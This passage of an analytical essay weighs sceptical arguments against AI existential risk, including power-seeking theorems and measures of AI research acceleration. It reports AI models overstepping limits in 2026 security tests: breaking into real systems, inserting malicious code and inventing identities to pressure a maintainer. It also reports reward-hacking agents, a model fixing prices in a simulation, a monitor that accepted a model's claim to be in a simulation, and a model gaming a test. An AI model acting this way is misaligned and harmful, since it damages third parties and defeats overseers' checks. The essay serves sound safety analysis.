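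The parody succeeds against anyone who thinks "smarter than a human" has no meaning, but it works less well against Pinker's claim. A cruise ship is bigger than a person in every dimension, and Alexander has to show that AI will exceed people at every ability that matters, which is an empirical question. Even then, he would need another premise to reach step 2, because knowing that a ship is bigger than a person doesn't tell you what the ship can do.

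According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, Pinker now admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become. That mistake makes his forecasts less reliable, but it doesn't refute his point about experiments.

### What the common factor does and doesn't prove

Alexander's best evidence about AI is the finding that a single factor explains nearly 80% of the variation in benchmark scores. It comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), for which Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected the scores of 77 language models on standard tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. The factor is the weighted average of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between models. Adding a second factor, mostly mathematics and coding,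 and a third, mostly programming, brought the total to about 97%.

Alexander has the number right, but he stretches it slightly when he applies it to "any benchmark". It describes this set of tests taken together, and Ruan and colleagues caution that such an analysis depends heavily on which models and tests one chooses. Still, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, on tasks that take many rounds of action. Further predictions they published in May 2024 held up well for models released over the following months. At least over that range, abilities rose together and predictably.

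This kind of correlation doesn't prove that one underlying ability produces all the scores. Within each family of models, the common factor rose with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. More training improved all the skills together, which would produce a common factor even if each skill depended on separate machinery inside the model. The logarithmic relationship also gives sceptics some support, because if one step up in ability takes ten times the computing power, three steps take a thousand times as much.

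Some sceptics think that the tests behind *g* miss a kind of intelligence. *Infinite midwit*, a post on the blog Experimental History, separates the "objective" intelligence that solves problems with clear answers from the "subjective" kind needed for a question like how to live a good life. It argues that researchers keep finding *g* because they keep testing only the objective kind. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) makes a more practical version of the point. Benchmarks use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, whereas office work involves other people, shifting goals and disagreement about whether anyone did the job well. Seizing power would presumably involve a lot of that too. *Infinite midwit* also says that the two kinds of intelligence "have nothing to do with each other", but if no test can measure the subjective kind, the blogger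 can't know that they are unrelated.

A single measure of AI progress can miss a great deal. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing frontier models by their perplexity, which is roughly how poorly a model predicts the next piece of an unfamiliar text before its makers refine it with further training. As Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 get much the same score, though GPT-5.2 came nearly three years later. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from getting models to reason before they answer. So Pinker is right to distrust a single scale. But the models still became far more capable in those years, and the risk argument is about what they can do.

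### Diminishing returns to intelligence

Even if Alexander is right that intelligence is roughly one quantity, each increase in it might bring smaller benefits. The political commentator Richard Hanania has argued this in an article on diminishing returns to intelligence and in conversations with Pinker and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanania also suggests that years of defending IQ against poor objections have primed people to imagine intelligence on a linear scale that extends across species and to machines.

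Noughts and crosses is the simplest example of diminishing returns to intelligence. A bright seven-year-old can learn never to lose, and after that no superintelligence can beat her. In chess, a grandmaster who starts without a queen may well lose to a decent club player. Toby Ord, who takes existential risk from AI very seriously, accepts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that even an optimal reasoner would need experiments, could lose at unbalanced games, and might find some chaotic systems impossible to predict. In a contest with AI, humanity would start with a large material advantage because it has the factories, armies and power stations.

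Hanson has long argued that progress usually comes from many small innovations that spread between firms, so no one system is likely to get far ahead of all the others. If he is right, a dangerous AI would face rivals almost as capable as itself, though people might still lose control to the whole group.

However, returns to intelligence may not diminish until far above the human level. Extra skill stops helping almost immediately in noughts and crosses, but the best human players of chess and Go turned out to be far from the best possible play without knowing it. Nobody can say which of these games politics or weapons research most resembles. Small advantages also matter a great deal in a contest. A trader who guesses right 52% of the time can steadily take money from traders who are right 50% of the time.

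Another gap in the argument is that AI can become more powerful without any one system becoming more intelligent. It can work faster, and its owners can run more copies. In 2026 Anthropic examined more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at the same time on its internal platform, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). A country that gained ten million engineers would be much stronger even if none of them was a genius. Hanania's point therefore applies much less to a very large number of competent systems than to a single brilliant one.

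### Thorstad on the intelligence explosion

The most careful sceptical treatment of the intelligence explosion is *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), by a philosopher at Vanderbilt University. Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he disputes that self-improving machines would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

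He starts with how strong that claim is. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim like this needs extraordinary evidence, and that a period of fast growth doesn't provide it. In 1960 a well-known model of world population, based on the trend of the time, predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. He then gives four reasons to expect self-improvement to slow down:

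- Good ideas get harder to find. For each billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s.
- One bottleneck can hold up everything. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster.
- Physics and resources set limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.
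- Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

Thorstad finds little evidence for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers's argument for one assumes that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, Chalmers compares Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who invented nothing similar. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with a talent for design, since some of Turing's contemporaries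 may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

His fourth reason is weaker than it looks, because "linear" depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A player who gains 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Ord concludes that whether chess programs have improved linearly or exponentially depends on the measure. The sceptical paper *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) had already used the same fact to argue that believers in the singularity can't simply assert that intelligence will grow exponentially.

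The point about bottlenecks is sound but less comforting than Thorstad suggests. Ord observes that if AI made research ten times faster, with no explosion, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. Tenfold is also the most that Thorstad's nine-tenths example allows. Thorstad argues convincingly that nobody has shown that growth would continue through many orders of magnitude, but a machine could be dangerous long before that point.

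### A simple model of AI that improves AI

Economists have a standard way to describe research that gets harder as it goes on, and Ord explains how recent work applies it to AI. Let *A* be the capability of AI and *R* the amount of research effort. Then

dA/dt = k · A^(1−β) · R^λ

Here *k* is a constant, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as *A* rises, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles what they achieve in the same time if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5.

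While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now let AI do all of it on a fixed stock of computers, and let *A* stand for how efficiently AI uses them. Doubling the efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same machines can run, so *R* is proportional to *A* and the equation becomes

dA/dt = k′ · A^(1+λ−β)

where k′ is a new constant. The percentage growth rate rises over time only if λ is greater than β. If the two are equal, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. In general, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table works through one case each way, starting from a first doubling that takes a year.

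| | λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 0.81 years | 1.23 years |
| Fifth doubling | 0.44 years | 2.3 years |
| Tenth doubling | 0.15 years | 6.5 years |
| First ten doublings together | 4.7 years | 30 years |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand. When λ is larger than β, that takes less than five years, and the tenth doubling takes eight weeks. When β is larger, the same improvement takes three decades, which is still substantial progress but slow enough for governments to react.

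Thorstad's own example allows a rough estimate of β. He cites research by Nicholas Bloom and others which found that the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chips nevertheless went on doubling in capacity about every two years, so it took about 18 times the effort to keep up the pace while chips improved some three-million-fold. In the model, growth stays steady only if A^β rises as fast as R^λ, which gives

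β ÷ λ = log 18 ÷ log 3,000,000 ≈ 0.19

So β was only about a fifth of λ. Ideas did get harder to find, as Thorstad says, but far too slowly to prevent an acceleration if better chips had also supplied the researchers.

That doesn't prove an explosion is coming. Chip research also needed factories, which software can't supply by itself, and ideas about AI may run out faster than ideas about chips. Ord warns that returns over a limited stretch don't show whether growth will eventually explode, and Thorstad made the same objection to Chalmers. Also, the *A* in this model measures efficiency, so a thousandfold rise means that the same computers can run a thousand times as many AI researchers, not that any one researcher is a thousand times cleverer.

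Taken literally, the left-hand column of the table ends in infinite capability after 5.3 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. His main addition to the model is the time each cycle takes, as one AI designs the next, engineers train it, and it starts work. If that time can't fall below some minimum, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however much each cycle adds. Ord expects such a minimum, because training a model takes months and designing new chipmaking machinery can take decades. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI replaced people, settle at a much faster exponential rate, and later flatten out. Some possible limits, such as a lack of data about things people seldom write down, are far below perfect intelligence.

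### Signs of acceleration in 2026

By late 2026 AI companies had begun to publish figures on how much AI contributes to their research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied greatly by type of work, with agents completing 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write the code that serves models to users. Infobae reported that Anthropic judged in September that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development and took some part in more than 90%.

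OpenAI concedes that some of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks people hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). OpenAI's researchers still credited people with nearly all the central ideas behind the latest models. The exceptions came from the team that does the first stage of training. One researcher there said the company's coding agent had found key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, and another said their own idea worked well only after the agent suggested a change. One interviewee had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

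These accounts show Thorstad's bottlenecks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) says that the tasks AI can't do will take up a growing share of researchers' time, and that computing power may run short as other obstacles disappear. OpenAI also asked staff, in separate questions, what share of their team's people or computing power they would give up to keep their best agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of the people and 30% of the computing power, which suggests that staff already regard computing power as scarcer than colleagues.

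Growing use of agents doesn't prove that research is going faster, so figures for results matter more. The Russian site ixbt.com reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI, which created the index, puts progress since late 2024 at 14 points a year. The difference is only 17%, while the work that agents did for each OpenAI researcher rose elevenfold between May and October. But most of the period covered by OpenAI's figure came before that surge, and the effects of research done in October won't appear until later models.

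METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found a larger effect at Anthropic, which had let it examine internal data and interview staff. Mowshowitz summarises its November findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. It saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

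This is the best evidence so far against Thorstad's expectation of a slowdown, but outsiders can't check the most relevant part because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks before publication. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The measurements are also rough. Lee noted that when METR estimated in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could do software tasks that take a person 12 hours, the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours.

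Much of the acceleration seems to come from using computers more efficiently rather than having more of them. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member, posting as Tenobrus in a personal capacity, who said this. It makes an explosion on a fixed stock of computers easier to imagine, since AI can improve efficiency without waiting for a factory. But an AI researcher still has to test promising ideas about training, and a thousand researchers would have to share the same machines.

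Mowshowitz draws a bolder conclusion from METR's report. He puts the speed-up several months ahead of the timeline in "AI 2027", and writes that full recursive self-improvement could arrive in less than a year if the trend is naively extrapolated. He allows that the companies could stop, the estimates could be wrong, or research could hit a bottleneck. His forecast is an interpretation of METR's figures for one company, not independent confirmation of them.

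A twofold speed-up is compatible with either column of the table, because people still do much of the work and the loop in the model has not closed. To know which column is right, observers would need to see whether progress keeps accelerating when AI does nearly all the research and the supply of computers stays the same. Even a speed-up that stopped at twofold would matter for step 4, because ten years' worth of advances would arrive in five. OpenAI's researchers recorded 77% more working weeks on safety and alignment in September than in January, but safety work would have to speed up as much as everything else to avoid falling further behind.

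## The case that machines would have no motive to harm us

Faster progress would make machines more capable, but capability alone doesn't give a machine a reason to act against people. Step 3 of the risk argument has to supply that reason. Many sceptics think it can't, because machines would lack our drives, have no goals of their own, or pick up goals close to ours while learning from us.

### Drives without evolution

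Pinker argued in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that people who expect a clever machine to seize power are confusing intelligence with ambition, and LeCun made a similar argument a year later in an article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. The two traits often go together in humans because our ancestors competed for food, mates and rank. Intelligence helped them win, but the desire to win evolved because those who had it left more descendants. Computers have no such evolutionary history. Engineers decide what they are for, and have no reason to make a translation program want status.

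Pinker and LeCun in effect agree with the orthogonality thesis here, since they treat intelligence and goals as separate. They disagree with Bostrom about which goals a machine is likely to end up with.

Their argument works well against films in which a computer becomes conscious and resents its makers. It fits modern AI less well, because engineers don't write motives into a language model. They train it on enormous amounts of human writing, then reward it for answers and actions that score well, which preserves whatever tendencies produce them. That is also a kind of selection, and the writing comes from humans, who did evolve to care about rank. We can't infer what a trained system will tend to do just from the fact that it didn't evolve.

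Conflict can also arise without a drive to dominate. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could settle on red cubes, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, they become rivals even though neither has anything against the other. In Russell's example, somebody asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given everyone tumours, because that is the fastest way to test treatments.

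In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes real cases of the same kind. One agent, rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's top, so it stood the red block on end. These agents had no malice and did what their reward encouraged. But both were very simple, and Thorstad doubts that we can learn much from their mistakes about a machine that understands what people mean.

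### Tools without goals

A machine could perhaps be intelligent without wanting anything. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks why an intelligent system couldn't play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting to do any of them. We attribute desires to most of our technology only loosely, if at all, and he sees no obvious reason why smart technology should be different.

Grace makes the point more precise by asking how much goal-directedness the risk argument needs. The argument works best for a *utility maximiser*, a system that always takes the action that leads to the highest score on some fixed measure of how good the world is. Such a system has a reason to control anything that could affect the score. But no physical system can do all the calculations this requires, so every real system falls short. Grace uses the term "pseudo-agents" for systems that push towards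 a goal without maximising anything. A thermostat is a very weak pseudo-agent. A better one might also open the windows, and a much more strongly goal-directed one might build a mining empire to pay for research into keeping your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

Most useful machines could be near the harmless end of this range. Grace imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of rules such as "if you are in the hallway, move north". It could tidy the house reliably for years without looking for new ways to do it, and nothing in its design would push it to become more single-minded. She also thinks buyers would favour such systems. If maximisers tend to do terrible things whenever somebody states their goal slightly wrong, milder versions of the problem will annoy customers long before anyone loses control of the world. She notes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules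 to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways.

The tool view was easier to defend in 2022. Companies now sell agents because a tool needs a person to make each decision, and people are slow and expensive. OpenAI's research agents already finish many tasks without help. A system that works towards a result for hours and tries another route when one fails has a goal in the sense that matters for risk, regardless of what it feels. Grace's argument about degree still applies. An agent can pursue a task persistently without being close to a maximiser, and nobody knows how far along her range a system has to be before it becomes dangerous.

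### Goals close enough to ours

If AI systems do have goals, those goals don't have to match ours perfectly to be acceptable. People's values differ too, and Grace points out that an AI whose values fell within the human range would be no worse for you, on average, than leaving the future to other people. So people who argue that AI is an existential risk have to show that its values will differ greatly from ours, not just that they will differ.

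Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI, has argued that small omissions from a machine's values could be disastrous. A machine that learned all our values except our dislike of boredom might fill the future with one perfect moment, repeated forever. Grace answers that a face without a nose also looks terrible, yet programs that learn to draw faces from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. Systems that learn from many examples tend to get everything slightly wrong rather than miss a whole feature, and Grace can't think of a slight error in a machine's version of human values that would be catastrophic.

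Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope added in a 2023 essay that developers can inspect and adjust every connection in an artificial network, and so have far more control over an AI than any parent has over a child. Thorstad tried Russell's example on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. He asked whether it would give everyone tumours if it were a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused, explaining that the point of a cure was to save lives and reduce suffering.

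This is the strongest of the no-motive arguments, because it relies on how engineers train AI. But the comparison with faces is weak because developers can't see a model's values the way anyone can see whether a face has a nose. They have to infer those values from the model's behaviour, and they can reward only the behaviour they observe. Grace herself allows that a system might understand its situation and pretend to have the intended goals until it is free to pursue others. Its real goals could then be almost anything, and more examples wouldn't necessarily bring them closer to ours, because the system would already be giving the right answers.

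Grace also observes that a goal usually has to be long-term to be dangerous. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game has no reason to save up for chess lessons. People rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so there may be little demand for machines that do, although she thinks long-term goals might also arise by accident in training.

### From useful to catastrophic

The other half of step 3 is instrumental convergence. Bostrom's well-known statement of it runs together two claims that Gallow and Thorstad separate, and Thorstad adds a further one that the risk argument needs:

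1. Power would help an agent to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would therefore be likely to pursue power.
3. They would pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

Claim 1 is hard to deny, and some definitions of power make it trivially true. But Claim 2 doesn't follow from it. Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but isn't going to try to make it, because the attempt would take up his life and probably fail. And if a machine's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, taking over the world first would delay the delivery.

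One reply is that a superintelligence could gain power with few downsides. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't know that the downsides are small without knowing what the agent wants. That seems too strong, because delay and the risk of failure are downsides for almost any goal, and greater ability reduces both. But a machine that also cared about people would count harm to them as a downside, and no amount of ability would remove it.

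Claim 3 is an even stronger claim. Most people pursue some money, but few would commit a serious crime for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks most people would find world domination unappealing even if they could achieve it.

### A power-seeking theorem in miniature

Some researchers have tried to prove that agents tend to seek power whatever their goals are. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) made the best-known attempt in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They set out to show that the case for this tendency doesn't depend on imagining machines as people.

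An agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to end state A. The right door leads to a junction where the agent can choose between end states B and C. It can't go back, and it stays forever in whichever end state it reaches. Each end state has a reward drawn independently at random from the same range, and the agent goes wherever the reward is highest.

The best of the three states is equally likely to be A, B or C, so it lies behind the right door two times in three. The agent goes right more often only because more of its possible goals are there, not because it values freedom or choice. With *n* end states on the right, the probability of going right is *n* ÷ (*n* + 1), or 99% when *n* is 99. If A stands for being switched off, an agent with a randomly chosen goal will usually avoid it, even without a survival instinct.

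Turner and colleagues' theorems don't need the rewards to be independent. If the rewards are 5, 1 and 0, there are six ways to distribute them among A, B and C, and four of these put the 5 on the right. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they are counting rearrangements like these. They prove that if one choice offers a copy of everything the other does, and the connections between the two meet certain conditions, then at least as many rearrangements favour that choice as favour the other, whatever the starting rewards.

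They also give power an exact definition:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *s* is the agent's current state and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being there. *V*(*s*) is the total reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards if it acts as well as possible. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the average is over all the reward functions the agent might have. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that can reach only A has a power of 1/2. One that can still choose between B and C has a power of 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such random numbers.

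Turner and colleagues apply the theory to the video game Pac-Man, with the usual scoring removed. If a ghost is immediately to Pac-Man's left, going left leads only to a single "game over" screen, while other directions leave thousands of outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although hardly any resemble the game's real score. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents of this kind would generally seek power by accumulating resources, to the detriment of other agents.

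These results apply to agents that always act optimally, in worlds with a finite number of states, but real systems don't act optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the argument to many kinds of imperfect decision-maker, provided that changing some setting, such as the goal, can redirect them from one outcome to another. This addresses much of the concern about optimality, but the argument still assumes that all the rearrangements are equally likely.

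### Trained systems are not random draws

Nobody chooses an AI's goals by randomly rearranging rewards. Thorstad illustrates why this matters with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. If he adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts, and 18 of them would make him prefer a crime. That doesn't mean he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, because his upbringing didn't set his values at random. A longer list of possible crimes wouldn't have made him more dangerous either.

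Training is supposed to shape AI as upbringing shaped Thorstad. Turner and colleagues accept the principle, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some rearrangements of rewards may be much more likely than others in practice. But they reply that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage bad behaviour. The disagreement is therefore about how reliably training works, which a theorem about rearranging rewards can't settle. The tomato-watering agent's designers also chose its reward deliberately, and it still behaved in a way they hadn't intended.

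Thorstad also argues against counting end states. His argument can be applied to the example with the doors by replacing A with "Dreamland", a network of 98 harmless states that the agent can never leave, each a slightly different way of counting sheep. The best of the 100 end states then lies in Dreamland 98% of the time. If the counting argument is sound, engineers could make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. But a clever agent might see that 98 ways of counting sheep are much the same as being switched off, in which case the number of end states is little help in predicting what it will do. A defender of the theorems could reply that the states outside Dreamland differ in ways agents care about. That may be true, but the theorems were meant to work without assumptions about what agents want.

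In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects that the theorems assume too little about designers for us to predict what designers will produce. He also points out that "power" in Turner and colleagues' sense is the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too. Getting from there to claim 3 depends on the conjecture about resources, for which Turner and colleagues give no detailed argument. They acknowledge that they don't yet understand when power-seeking disempowers others.

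### How far random goals lead

Gallow takes the opposite approach and grants the assumption that Thorstad rejects. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires really are a random draw from all possible desires, and asks what decision theory predicts about her. For any two options whatever, she is as likely to prefer the first as the second. But with more than two options, or with a series of decisions, he finds three biases:

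- Sia is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance.
- In many decisions she is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them.
- She favours choices that allow her more choices later.

The third is consistent with the two-doors example. If Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others, she will take today's only if it is her favourite, which happens one time in ten.

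However, Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement, which make up the rest of Bostrom's list. The option that leaves more choices open can be the more dangerous one. Suppose Sia can either accept a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same decision again. More of her possible plans begin with roulette, so with random desires she is much more likely to start by risking her life. Killing off humanity might also leave her with fewer choices, since people would no longer be presenting her with new ones. Even her bias towards keeping her desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that has dropped a goal isn't failing to pursue any goal it still has.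 That may be right about rationality, but an agent that has a goal now can still see that changing it would make success less likely.

Gallow concludes that these biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome. A bias can make an outcome more likely and still leave it unlikely. For example, people asked to pick a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they still very rarely choose it.

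His results aren't entirely reassuring. He proves that in a single decision with *n* options, Sia has at least a 1 in 2^(*n*−1) chance of choosing any given one. With three options, that is at least 25% for each, which is alarming if one of them is to get rid of us. With ten it falls to about 0.2%, but this is only a minimum, and there might be many ways to get rid of us. Gallow shows that Bostrom's conclusion doesn't follow from random desires alone, but not that a machine with random desires would be safe. To find out more, he thinks, we need to study what future AI systems are likely to want.

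### Two meanings of intelligence

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, in their 2022 paper, object to how the risk argument combines its premises. They think it uses "intelligence" in two senses:

1. To outdo humanity at everything that matters, a machine would need *general* intelligence, the broad kind that people have. That includes the ability to think about one's goals and ask whether they are worth pursuing.
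2. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal, whatever it is.
3. So no single meaning of "intelligence" makes both parts of the argument true.

A machine with general intelligence could notice that turning people into paperclips is pointless, while one with only instrumental intelligence would keep making paperclips but might not be able to defeat us. Thorstad describes a related "wise fool problem", in which arguments for existential risk assume agents wise enough to overthrow humanity but too foolish to grasp why they shouldn't. Müller and Cannon accept that a merely instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly, but they would not call that a risk from superintelligence.

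The usual reply is that being able to question a goal doesn't give you a reason to drop it. When people reconsider what they want, they judge it by other things they care about. A machine that cared only about paperclips could understand moral philosophy better than we do and use it only to predict how people would vote, just as a good con artist can know exactly why fraud is wrong and still commit it. The reply fails if, as some philosophers think, anyone who fully understood a moral truth would be moved by it. Philosophers have argued about that for a very long time, and nobody should rely heavily on either answer.

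Today's models give some evidence that a system can understand that an action is wrong without being motivated to avoid it. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 reasoned its way into fixing prices in a simulated business, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. So although GPT-4o identified what was wrong with Russell's plan in its conversation with Thorstad, an answer in a chat is weak evidence of what a system will do in the middle of a long task.

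### Two readings of the 2026 incidents

Security tests that went wrong in 2026 provided better evidence about how models behave. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems. It disclosed the first three in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and judged at the time that they were closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models.

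There is a good case for that reading. In each test, Claude was told to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said it had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. They didn't say which systems were off limits, and the models were running without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. The people who set up the tests therefore share the blame for what happened.

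In September Anthropic revised its explanation of the incidents, attributing them partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness. Its researchers had gone back to points in the middle of the runs, changed the evidence in front of the model, and let it continue. When they made it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model was more likely to mention possible harm but acted much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked far less often when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realised that its surroundings were real, although it carried on in most reruns.

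In a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to press the person who ran it to accept the code, as Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, most of them with Mythos 5. This time the internet access was deliberate, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out, and AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that the test conditions were intentionally permissive.

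In October AISI published its own investigation into why Mythos 5 had done this. When its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often. Yet when they asked it separately, it often described such an attack as harmful.

Both readings are partly right. Human carelessness explains how the models got the opportunity, but not why a model that could explain what was wrong with an attack carried it out anyway. Nobody had asked for fake identities, and an ordinary tool doesn't invent them when it meets an obstacle.

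### Reckless pursuit and a lasting drive

The incidents also include a small case of instrumental convergence. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an account, so it looked for money to buy one. Nobody had trained it to seek money for its own sake, but money was useful for the task, as Omohundro predicted. It looked for only enough to buy one number, and when it found no money, it looked for a free workaround. This fits Thorstad's claim 2 on a tiny scale but doesn't support claim 3.

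Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other copies of themselves or tried to hide what they had done. In some cases the models tried to abandon the task. A search of about 481 million records of activity by Anthropic's models found no other case as serious. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, looked for signs that four leading models would sabotage research and confirmed none. If today's models had a general urge to undermine their makers, these searches should probably have found more.

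Some caution is warranted because the researchers relied heavily on what the models wrote while working, and models don't write down everything that affects their decisions. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. One of Anthropic's automated monitors read the model's reasoning, accepted its claim that it was in a simulation, and would not have raised an alarm.

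A lasting drive for power may also matter less than it seems. These runs took between about 10 and 34 hours, and any interest in money ended with the task. An agent told to increase a company's market share over ten years would have a use for money and influence throughout, even with no ambition of its own. If it were as reckless as Mythos 5, the harm it did would depend largely on the length and scale of its task. Such an agent might still stop well short of taking over, and people might catch it first (see step 4).

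Grace ended each of her counterarguments with a brief description of how the world would look if that counterargument were right. Four years later, some of these descriptions are accurate.

| What Grace expected to see if she was right | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Demand mostly for tools, with few strongly goal-directed agents | Anthropic alone has had more than 30,000 agents running at once |
| Agents that pursue goals but rarely do anything shocking | True of nearly all use, with the break-ins as exceptions |
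| Agents that care about near-term results and have no long-term schemes | Fits what researchers have found so far |
| Models that turn out much as their makers trained them to be | Often, but tests before release gave no warning of Mythos 5's recklessness |

The last row matters most for the future, since better training could remove the problem. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) reports some success with older Claude models. Training a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour almost to nothing in a test built from fictional dilemmas. This supports Grace, because the model carried what it had learned into a quite different situation. Training on examples that closely resembled the test also improved the score but didn't help in separate audits, which shows that a model can learn to pass a test without becoming any better behaved elsewhere.

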